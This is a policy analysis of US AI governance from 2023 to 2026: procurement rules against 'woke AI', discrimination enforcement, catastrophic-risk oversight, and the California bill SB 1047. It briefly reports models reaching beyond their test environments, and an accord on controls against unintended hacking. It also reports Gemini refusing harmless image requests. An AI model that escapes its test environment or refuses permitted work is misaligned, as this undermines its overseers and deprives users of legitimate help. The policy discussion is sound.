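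The plan included more substantial measures against catastrophic risk than its rhetoric about red tape would suggest. CAISI would evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The White House also wanted every institution that receives federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. It called for enforcing this requirement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation", and for a way for suppliers to share data on suspicious buyers, since a buyer refused by one company can otherwise try another.

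According to another passage in AGORA's copy, engineers often can't explain why a model produced a given output. The White House proposed a research programme on interpretability and systems for controlling AI, led by the Pentagon's research agency. It justified the programme on defence grounds, since an unpredictable system could get people killed, without using the language of existential risk. Researchers worried about losing control of AI had already been asking for much the same research.

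The White House also told CAISI to study Chinese frontier models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship", a political task that Biden's institute had not performed in its published evaluations. In September 2025 the centre reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated inaccurate and misleading party narratives several times as often as American models did. To get that result, someone had to decide which statements about China were misleading, which is effectively a judgement about misinformation. Few Americans would object to the centre applying such a judgement to a foreign government's propaganda.

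### "Woke AI" and federal purchasing

On the day he published the plan, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It concerns large language models that federal agencies buy. These have to follow two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- **Truth-seeking:** a model should answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
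- **Ideological neutrality:** a model should be nonpartisan and not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Trump defined DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) to include suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex, and discrimination based on race or sex, which civil rights groups also oppose. But the definition also covers "concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism. Scholars disagree about how much these concepts explain, and a model that summarised the arguments for them would not be distorting facts.

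Trump gave three examples without naming the products. One model had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in its pictures, which matches what Google's Gemini did in 2024. Another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. A third generated the claim that nobody should "misgender" a person even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The first two are failures by almost any standard, and a conventional bias test ought to catch the second, since it involves unequal treatment by race.

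Trump called DEI "an existential threat to reliable AI". Two years earlier, Harris had stretched "existential" to cover faulty insurance algorithms and misinformation. Trump also kept the word "trustworthy" from the title of Biden's order to describe the AI his principles were meant to produce.

Vought's guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), came out on 11 December 2025, three weeks after the deadline. It restated the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI", so as written the principle applies equally to right-wing dogmas. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules and give staff a way to report outputs that break the principles. National security systems are exempt, and the memorandum expires after two years unless the budget director extends it.

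A vendor must supply at least an acceptable use policy, the summary documents that developers usually publish about a model, user guides, and a channel for complaints. Most large developers already had these. An agency that wants more may ask about system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), the kinds of output that safety filters block, red-teaming for bias, and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. It may also request the results of bias evaluations, for which Vought suggested pairs of prompts on political topics. Auditors test for discrimination in the same way, but they vary a name or pronoun instead of a party or policy.

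The rule puts bias results in its optional part, so the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* overstated it by reporting that vendors would have to measure and disclose their models' political bias. Merve Hickok (2026), who had also criticised how companies carried out the 2023 commitments, thought the guidance too weak because it lets vendors evaluate themselves and gives existing contracts little scrutiny.

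The Biden administration had also tried to influence chatbots through purchasing, and a comparison shows how the two approaches differ.

| | Biden's order and budget office guidance | Trump's order and budget office guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of concern | Discriminatory, misleading, inflammatory, unsafe or deceptive | Untruthful or ideologically slanted |
| Duty on agencies | Encouragement to ask vendors for test results | Contract terms requiring compliance |
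| Tests for bias | Part of the red-teaming that agencies could ask about | Optional, with political prompts as the example |
| Consequence for the vendor | Whatever the contract provided | Possible termination, with the vendor paying to remove the system |
| Catastrophic risk | In the same list, under "unsafe" | Not covered |

### The objection about viewpoint

Critics replied that Trump was doing what he had accused Biden of doing. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the campaign against "woke AI" a civil liberties nightmare. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's explainer *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) called the campaign's implications for Black communities "deeply concerning". If the government can end a contract because a model's answers favour the wrong ideas, an official has to decide which ideas are wrong, and a company that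 wants the contract has a reason to change the answers.

Trump wrote in the order that the government "should be hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace", but that as a buyer it has a duty not to pay for models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. A company can still sell a left-wing chatbot to other customers. According to the Federal Register text, vendors can also meet the neutrality principle by disclosing a model's ideological judgements through its system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents, without handing over its weights.

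This answer is reasonable because a government may choose the content of its own services. The same reasoning supports Biden's advice on "misleading" and "inflammatory" outputs from federal chatbots. Disclosure is also a mild remedy, because a company can keep the views in its model's outputs as long as it discloses them.

Two problems remain. Developers can meet the neutrality requirement through disclosure, but not the truth-seeking one, so an official who thinks a model's account of racism is false can still call it a breach. The order also applies to how developers build the model. Few will train a separate one for the government, so a term in a federal contract may change what everybody else's chatbot says. The Supreme Court has put some limits on such conditions. In 2013 it ruled that the government could not require health groups to adopt a policy against prostitution in return for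 money to fight AIDS, because the condition extended beyond the funded programme. Whether a chatbot contract goes too far in the same way would depend on its terms.

Trump's rule has more legal force because agencies must write compliance into contracts and can end them if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Biden's budget office had only encouraged agencies to ask for test results.

### Discrimination by machines

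Discrimination law still applies, although the safety programmes no longer mention discrimination. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act cover lenders and landlords who use software, and federal employment law covers hiring tools. But the government has become less willing to enforce one part of discrimination law.

An employer can discriminate illegally in two ways. Disparate treatment is treating people differently because of a protected trait, for example by programming a tool to reject women. Disparate impact is using a rule that looks neutral but screens out one group much more often than others, without a good enough business reason. AI systems usually discriminate in the second way, as did the hiring tool described in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

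In April 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. He argued that such rules push employers to balance outcomes by race and sex instead of judging individuals on merit. The order removed federal enforcers from most of the cases that "algorithmic discrimination" had described. Rejected applicants can still sue under the employment statute, which contains a disparate-impact rule that a president cannot repeal, but they first have to find out that software rejected them and then pay for the lawyers and statisticians themselves.

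On 11 December 2025, the same day Vought issued his guidance on neutrality, Trump signed an order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order singled out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which Trump argued might force models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups.

If two groups repay loans at different rates, a model often cannot both predict repayment accurately and approve the groups at equal rates. This tradeoff is a dispute about fairness in lending, but Trump described it in the same terms of truth and falsehood that his purchasing order applied to chatbots. By the end of 2025, federal policy treated political slant in a chatbot as a defect to address in contracts, while it left unequal results from a hiring program mostly to private lawsuits.

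### Catastrophic risk in 2026

Meanwhile, federal policy on dangerous capabilities became more active. In June 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had raised alarm about AI-assisted hacking, Trump signed an order on cybersecurity and advanced AI. The order's safeguards include a classified process for benchmarking advanced models. In *New Executive Order Strengthens AI Oversight and Cybersecurity as Technology Advances*, a statement from Americans for Responsible Innovation, Giovanni Rocco welcomed the order as one of the government's strongest actions to date on cybersecurity and frontier AI security risks.

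Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) thought the order's focus on cyber capabilities was understandable but too narrow. They wanted officials to also consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and models' ability to do AI research on their own, when deciding which models the order covers. These additions were further catastrophic risks, whereas critics of a narrow scope in 2023 had asked for bias and workers' rights to be included.

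A draft bill of 16 June from the House Science Committee (2026) would give the testing centre a permanent basis in law as the "Center for AI Security and Innovation", part of NIST. The old institute's consortium of companies and researchers had also returned as the NIST AI Consortium, with six task groups on measurement and evaluation. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* described the change as part of the administration's shift in approach.

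Trump obtained his own set of voluntary commitments on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. All but xAI had also signed Biden's commitments. The companies agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
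2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

Mascellino mentions no pledge on bias, misinformation or watermarking. The list of risks resembles the red-teaming pledge of July 2023 without its fifth item, on societal risks such as bias, and so does the interim list in Biden's order. Self-replication is also missing, but "alignment" and unintended hacking partly overlap with it. The hacking clause followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI of recent cases in which models reached beyond their test environments.

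The accord asks for an outside auditor, which the 2023 commitments did not, but it is just as unenforceable. Trump called it "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The White House was therefore using the word "safety" again, but for a list that did not include bias.

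The same day, he ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the testing centre got its third name in under two years. On its *Super intelligence* page, NIST calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST says the centre measures the performance, reliability and security of AI systems and evaluates frontier models. NIST still offers voluntary guidelines for "trustworthy and responsible" technology, although it dropped "responsible AI" from its agreement with researchers in March 2025. The most specific public list of what the centre tests is still the one from June 2025, which gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples.

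Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted legal requirements instead of moral obligation. He opposed a general pause, but in a November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he outlined legislation for the companies building the most advanced models. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

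These measures address catastrophic risk, especially AI development that moves faster than anyone can check it. None covers discrimination in hiring or lending, or what a chatbot may say about politics. The power to block training would go far beyond Biden's order, which only required companies to report.

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture". This means that an industry has bent regulation to its own advantage, usually by supporting rules that smaller rivals can't afford. Some smaller companies had feared the same in July 2023, when Microsoft favoured licences for powerful models. The accusation is more plausible for audits and resident evaluators, which a rich company can easily pay for, than for the waiting period, which would first slow down the leading laboratories, including Anthropic.

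## Did the bundling make the charge more credible?

Amodei's 2026 plan dealt only with catastrophic risk, and Sacks attacked it as regulatory capture, not censorship. One remark proves little, but it suggests that opponents of AI regulation choose their arguments according to what a measure covers. If so, putting bias in the same documents as biological weapons may have given them a censorship argument they would otherwise have lacked.

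### The charge came first

Andreessen's first essay predates both the commitments and the order, so neither can have started the charge. Some bundling did come before his essay, since the federal research plan of May 2023 called bias a safety concern, but he drew his evidence from social media rather than the plan.

The bundling could have made the charge more believable, even though the charge was an old one. By December 2024, House staff could cite a federal framework, a set of company pledges and a presidential order, while Andreessen had made the charge without relying on any of them. But critics made little of the commitments for almost seventeen months, and if the wording had been obviously incriminating, someone would probably have seized on it sooner. In the meantime, Google's Gemini chatbot had produced its notorious pictures, and Mark Zuckerberg had written that officials pressed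 Meta over lawful posts. Either may have persuaded more people than any White House document did, but the timing isn't enough to determine which had the most influence.

### What critics quoted

No one seems to have counted systematically which parts of the 2023 documents critics used. The table covers only six prominent, hand-picked attacks.

| Critic | Complaint | Use of wording on bias or misinformation | Use of wording on weapons or loss of control |
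|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Lukianoff, February 2024 | A few people would decide which ideas others may explore | Objected to regulating "hate speech", a phrase the order lacks | Not part of the complaint |
| Neil Chilson, March 2024 | Misuse of the Defense Production Act | Went through the harms in the order's statement of purpose | Argued that the act doesn't cover these risks |
| Republican platform, July 2024 | "Radical Leftwing ideas" | Cited no passage | Cited no passage |
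| House report, December 2024 | Censorship | Objected to "harmful bias" and "misinformation" as vague | Cited the reporting duty together with civil rights enforcement |
| Trump's Executive Order 14179, January 2025 | "Ideological bias" | Cited no passage | Cited no passage |
| Howard Lutnick, June 2025 | Censorship "under the guise of national security" | Cited no passage | Cited no passage |

Three of these six critics cited no passage, so the exact wording can't have mattered much to them. Only Chilson and the House staff worked closely from the texts, and both relied heavily on the language about bias and misinformation or disinformation. None of the six based the censorship charge on the passages about pathogens, hacking or self-replication.

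The best evidence that the grouping helped critics is the sentence in which the House staff linked the reporting duty to the attorney general's work on discrimination. The reporting duty alone is a poor example of censorship, because its interim list of tests left out bias. An order that covered only dangerous capabilities would not have included the work on discrimination.

In March 2025 the committee's chairman, Jim Jordan, asked sixteen companies for their communications with the Biden administration about "content moderation and suppression". Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists the recipients, which are exactly the sixteen companies that had signed the commitments. They include Palantir and Salesforce, which are not known mainly for chatbots, but not Elon Musk's xAI, which makes a chatbot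 but had not signed. Jordan was in effect treating a signature as grounds for suspicion. If the commitments had covered only biological weapons, the list of signatories would have been an odd place to look for evidence of suppressed opinions.

A security label alone would not have prevented criticism. The Senate Commerce Committee warned that "anti-free speech bureaucrats" were turning to AI, and cited as its example CISA, a security agency that had taken up questions of truth and falsehood. The White House later grouped security with such questions under the word "safety".

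### Google's pictures

Google gave Gemini the ability to generate pictures of people at the start of February 2024 and withdrew it about three weeks later. Users had found that the chatbot put people of colour in historical settings where they would not normally appear, and some accused it of bias against white people, according to AP's *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity*. House staff suggested in their December report that the commitments and the order may have caused this behaviour. If they were right, this would be the only known case in which the bundling changed what an AI system produced.

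Google gave a different explanation. An image generator learns from captioned pictures and tends to reproduce whatever is most common among them. If most photographs labelled "doctor" show white men, most of the doctors it generates will be white men too. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), the Google executive responsible, wrote that the company had tuned the feature to avoid faults in earlier generators, including violent or sexual images and a narrow range of people. He explained that a narrow range would serve a worldwide audience badly, since someone who asks for a picture of football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity.

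The tuning failed to account for requests where showing a range of people makes no sense, such as those about a particular historical group. The model also became far more cautious than Google had intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan added that the company had not wanted it to refuse to create pictures of any group.

This was a failure of bias mitigation even by a fairly conventional standard. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) describes bias as a gap between how often something appears in a model's output and how often it occurs in the world. A varied set of medieval popes widens that gap, although a varied set of football players narrows it.

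The order is an unlikely cause. When Google launched the feature, the order's only demand on developers was the Commerce Department's survey, which was a few days old. Google might have anticipated the later guidance from the budget office and NIST, but it had no instruction on bias to follow.

The commitments are a better candidate. Google had signed them more than six months earlier. They may well have covered Imagen 2, the model behind the feature, since the White House gave the older DALL-E 2 as its example of the frontier in image generation. The introduction also refers to "ensuring that the technology does not promote bias and discrimination", which a nervous manager could have taken as a reason to tune the model harder against bias.

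But the House report also cites a Google employee's testimony that external testing was the only area of the commitments the company "hadn't already done". Google was therefore already working on bias when it signed, which fits Raghavan's account. OpenAI had also worked on bias before the commitments. In July 2022, a year earlier, it announced that it had adjusted DALL-E 2 to show a more diverse range of people, and described the change as a matter of both bias and safety. Companies had their own reasons to do this kind of tuning and could group bias with safety without help from the White House.

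The testimony doesn't fully settle the matter, because the external testing that Google added was supposed to cover societal risks as well as weapons, so the one new practice did involve bias. Outside testers might have complained that the pictures were too uniform, and engineers might have overreacted. But testers who examined the feature properly should also have noticed the popes. Michigan Public (2024) reported that after the episode Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised staff changes that included "robust evals and red-teaming", so Google's proposed fix included more of the testing that the White House had asked for.

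Later inquiries have produced evidence of pressure on Google, but over other products. PPC Land's *Google reverses censorship policies after congressional probe* (2025) reports that on 23 September 2025 the company told Jordan's committee that the Biden administration's pressure had been "unacceptable and wrong", and links the admission to moderation on technology platforms and changes at YouTube. Google and Meta executives appeared before a Senate committee the following month. The hearing was about the removal of social media posts on the coronavirus pandemic, according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025).

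By March 2026 Jordan was focusing on Europe. He wrote to ten companies, this time including xAI, insisting that his subpoenas covered their dealings with foreign officials. The companies had already handed over thousands of internal documents and communications with the European Commission, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026).

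No known public document or testimony shows an official asking Google to change Gemini's pictures, or an engineer citing the commitments as the reason for the tuning. Either would strongly support the House staff's suggestion. The lack of both is some evidence against it, because by late 2025 Google was willing to criticise the Biden administration and would have lost little by adding Gemini to the complaint. It isn't conclusive, since the company's lawyers had no reason to volunteer more than Jordan had asked for.

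Whatever caused them, the pictures made the censorship charge more credible than a clause in a pledge could. Anyone could see from them that a company had adjusted its model for social reasons and got the facts wrong. They did not show that a government had asked for the adjustment. To argue that, critics needed an official document about bias in AI, such as the one the White House had published.

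### A California bill about catastrophe only

A measure that left bias out altogether would show whether opponents made the same charge anyway. The nearest thing to one is California's Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined four "critical harms":

- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties
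- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carries out or gives precise instructions for
- casualties or damage on the same scale from a model that acts with little human supervision, in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity

The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. A developer would not have been liable if its chatbot repeated a passage from a microbiology textbook, even if a poisoner had read it. Legislators left a good deal of lawful speech outside the bill, and nothing in the definition concerns bias, stereotypes or false statements.

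In other respects the bill was much tougher than anything Biden had done. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train, along with some modified versions. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and the state attorney general could have sued.

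The comparison is imperfect. A separate part of the bill proposed a public computing cluster to support AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) also opened its analysis with a letter from AI company employees whose list of risks ran from inequality, through "manipulation and misinformation", to human extinction. Opponents could therefore point to the same kind of bundling that House staff later found in the commitments, though here it had no connection with the duties on developers.

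They made little of it. The most telling objection came from Andreessen's own firm, Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had investments in nearly 100 AI developers. In a fourteen-page letter to Wiener on 2 August, its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, argued that the bill's thresholds would soon catch startups, that executives would have to certify uncertain risks under penalty of perjury, and that hackers could exploit a compulsory shutdown switch. He also argued that the bill was vague, would burden open-source developers, and interfered with interstate commerce. He added that its benefits would be small because building biological weapons was already a crime.

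When Andreessen's firm responded to a binding law about existential risk, it complained about liability and costs, not censorship. The closest it came was a footnote citing two free speech cases to support the point that people avoid lawful activity when a law is unclear, but the activity it was worried about was developing AI. Ten months earlier, Andreessen had put "trust and safety" and "existential risk" on the same list of enemies.

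Other opponents also had practical objections:

- NVCA's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024), from the venture capital industry's association, objected to vague standards and severe penalties and predicted that startups would leave the state.
- Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) were concerned about open-source developers, who publish models for others to modify.
- The free-market groups that signed the R Street Institute's *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047* foresaw a gradual end to open models near the frontier, which researchers use to study safety.
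- House Science Committee Democrats thought the standards and tests that the bill depended on were still too undeveloped.

The Assembly committee rejected much of this. It called the bill's requirements "not onerous" and pointed out that the shutdown requirement covered only models that developers controlled.

One technology industry group, Chamber of Progress, did make an argument about speech. Its *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* argued that computer code is speech and that the bill would be a prior restraint, meaning a government restriction on expression before publication. Unlike the censorship charge, this argument concerns a developer's right to publish a model, and it would apply as readily to a rule about weapons as to one about stereotypes. The group did not allege that California wanted chatbots to favour some opinions.

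Some people who disliked the federal documents' social aims did not object to the bill's purpose. Musk, who had complained about companies training AI to be "woke", publicly supported the bill in August 2024. The Foundation for American Innovation, whose economist Samuel Hammond had praised the order's attention to weapons, opposed the bill, but Chamber of Progress quotes the foundation as calling the measures "ostensibly reasonable" and criticizing the vague enforcement system around them.

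Wiener accepted several changes. The final text replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" against critical harm, which Ramaswamy had called undefined, with the more familiar duty to take reasonable care. It also required a statement of compliance instead of a certificate under penalty of perjury. Eight organisations still wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on 28 August to ask for a veto, and Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) named Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic speaker of the House, as another critic. The Assembly approved the bill that day, after the state Senate had passed it by 32 votes to 1 in May. Newsom vetoed it a month later, as FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) records. He objected to the bill's narrowness, complaining that it concentrated on the largest models and ignored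 whether a system was making critical decisions.

Newsom signed a successor, Senate Bill 53, in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their plans for catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Anthropic supported it. According to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, the California Chamber of Commerce, the trade group TechNet and OpenAI opposed it because they wanted a national policy. Their objection, too, was about who should regulate AI, not about what chatbots may say.

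However, some of the difference between the arguments made in California and in Washington must be due to the audience and the officials involved, and two bills are too few to say how much. A firm that wants to persuade a Democratic state senator will leave out arguments that appeal mainly to Republicans. No one in Sacramento had emailed Twitter about vaccine posts, as federal officials had. The federal documents also came from a president who was running for re-election.

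Still, the opposition was at least as fierce when the text left out bias, so it is hard to believe that bundling caused the opposition to AI regulation. Bundling more likely affected which arguments opponents used, and those arguments call for different responses. A legislator can answer a complaint about perjury by deleting the word, or a complaint about startups by raising a threshold, as Wiener tried to do, but no similar amendment would satisfy someone who believes that the testing agency exists to control opinion.

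### How partisans respond

Surveys offer some evidence on whether conservatives react differently to bias and safety. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch questioned 1,756 Americans from an online panel between 1 and 6 March 2024, starting eight days after Google paused Gemini's generation of pictures of people. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how important several features were to them in choosing an AI service. Preventing illegal, dangerous or harmful content and reducing bias were both popular, with average ratings of 5.65 and 5.54 respectively.

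Political views made a small difference. The survey placed people on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. With party, age, sex and other factors held constant, each step towards conservative was associated with a 0.11-point drop in the importance people gave to reducing bias, or about two-thirds of a point over the whole scale. For safety, the drop was 0.04 points per step, too small to distinguish from no effect in a sample of this size.

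This fits only loosely with the idea that bias work divides Americans politically more than safety work does. The two estimates' margins of error overlap, and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch did not test the difference between them. The safety question also covered much more than weapons, so conservatives who approved of blocking "harmful" content may have had bomb recipes in mind while liberals were thinking of racist jokes.

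More surprisingly, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that American respondents who cared strongly about free expression were no less supportive of safety measures or bias reduction than everyone else. They suggest that people may not equate a machine's output with human speech. If so, the comparison with social media, on which the censorship charge depends, had not yet convinced much of the public, even though the Gemini pictures were recent.

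*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) used surveys from 2022 and 2023 and found a wider partisan divide. Republican officials were less supportive of auditing hiring software for bias (regression coefficient −0.386) and of rules to make AI systems "safe, robust, and fair" (−0.307), which bundle safety with fairness. They were also less supportive of government regulation of AI in general (−0.363) and of taxes on companies that use robots (−0.298), which have nothing to do with speech or discrimination. Most of the divide therefore looks like a disagreement about government intervention. Adding "fair" to "safe" doesn't seem to have reduced Republican support much, but a convincing comparison would need a rule about safety alone.

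Neither survey compared people's trust in a bundled proposal with their trust in an unbundled one, and no published experiment appears to have done so. The effect of bundling on public belief can therefore only be inferred. Researchers could easily test it by describing the same testing institute to three random groups, as checking for weapons risks, for bias or for both, and asking each group whether it expected the institute to censor political opinions.

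### If the pledge had left out bias

Critics would still have had most of their best evidence if the White House had ended its red-teaming list at self-replication and put bias and trust-and-safety teams in a separate document. They could still have pointed to officials pressing social media companies about lawful posts and to Gemini's historically inaccurate images, and NIST might still have suggested filters for "false" content a year later. Republicans who cited no passage in 2024 and 2025 could have given the same speeches.

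The voluntary commitments let House staff connect evidence that officials had pressured Facebook, which isn't about AI, with evidence that Google's model was badly tuned, which isn't about officials. The commitments showed the same White House obtaining promises about bias, under the heading Safety, from the companies that build the models. This made it more credible that an official might use safety work to influence what a chatbot says, but it added almost nothing to the claim that one had done so.

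This effect was probably modest, and larger among congressional staff and lawyers, who argue from documents, than among voters. It also proved hard to reverse. US AISI had left bias out of its misuse guidance more than ten months before Lutnick complained of censorship. But when Harris announced the institute, its brief included algorithmic discrimination, and critics who remembered that had no particular reason to read the scope section of a technical draft.
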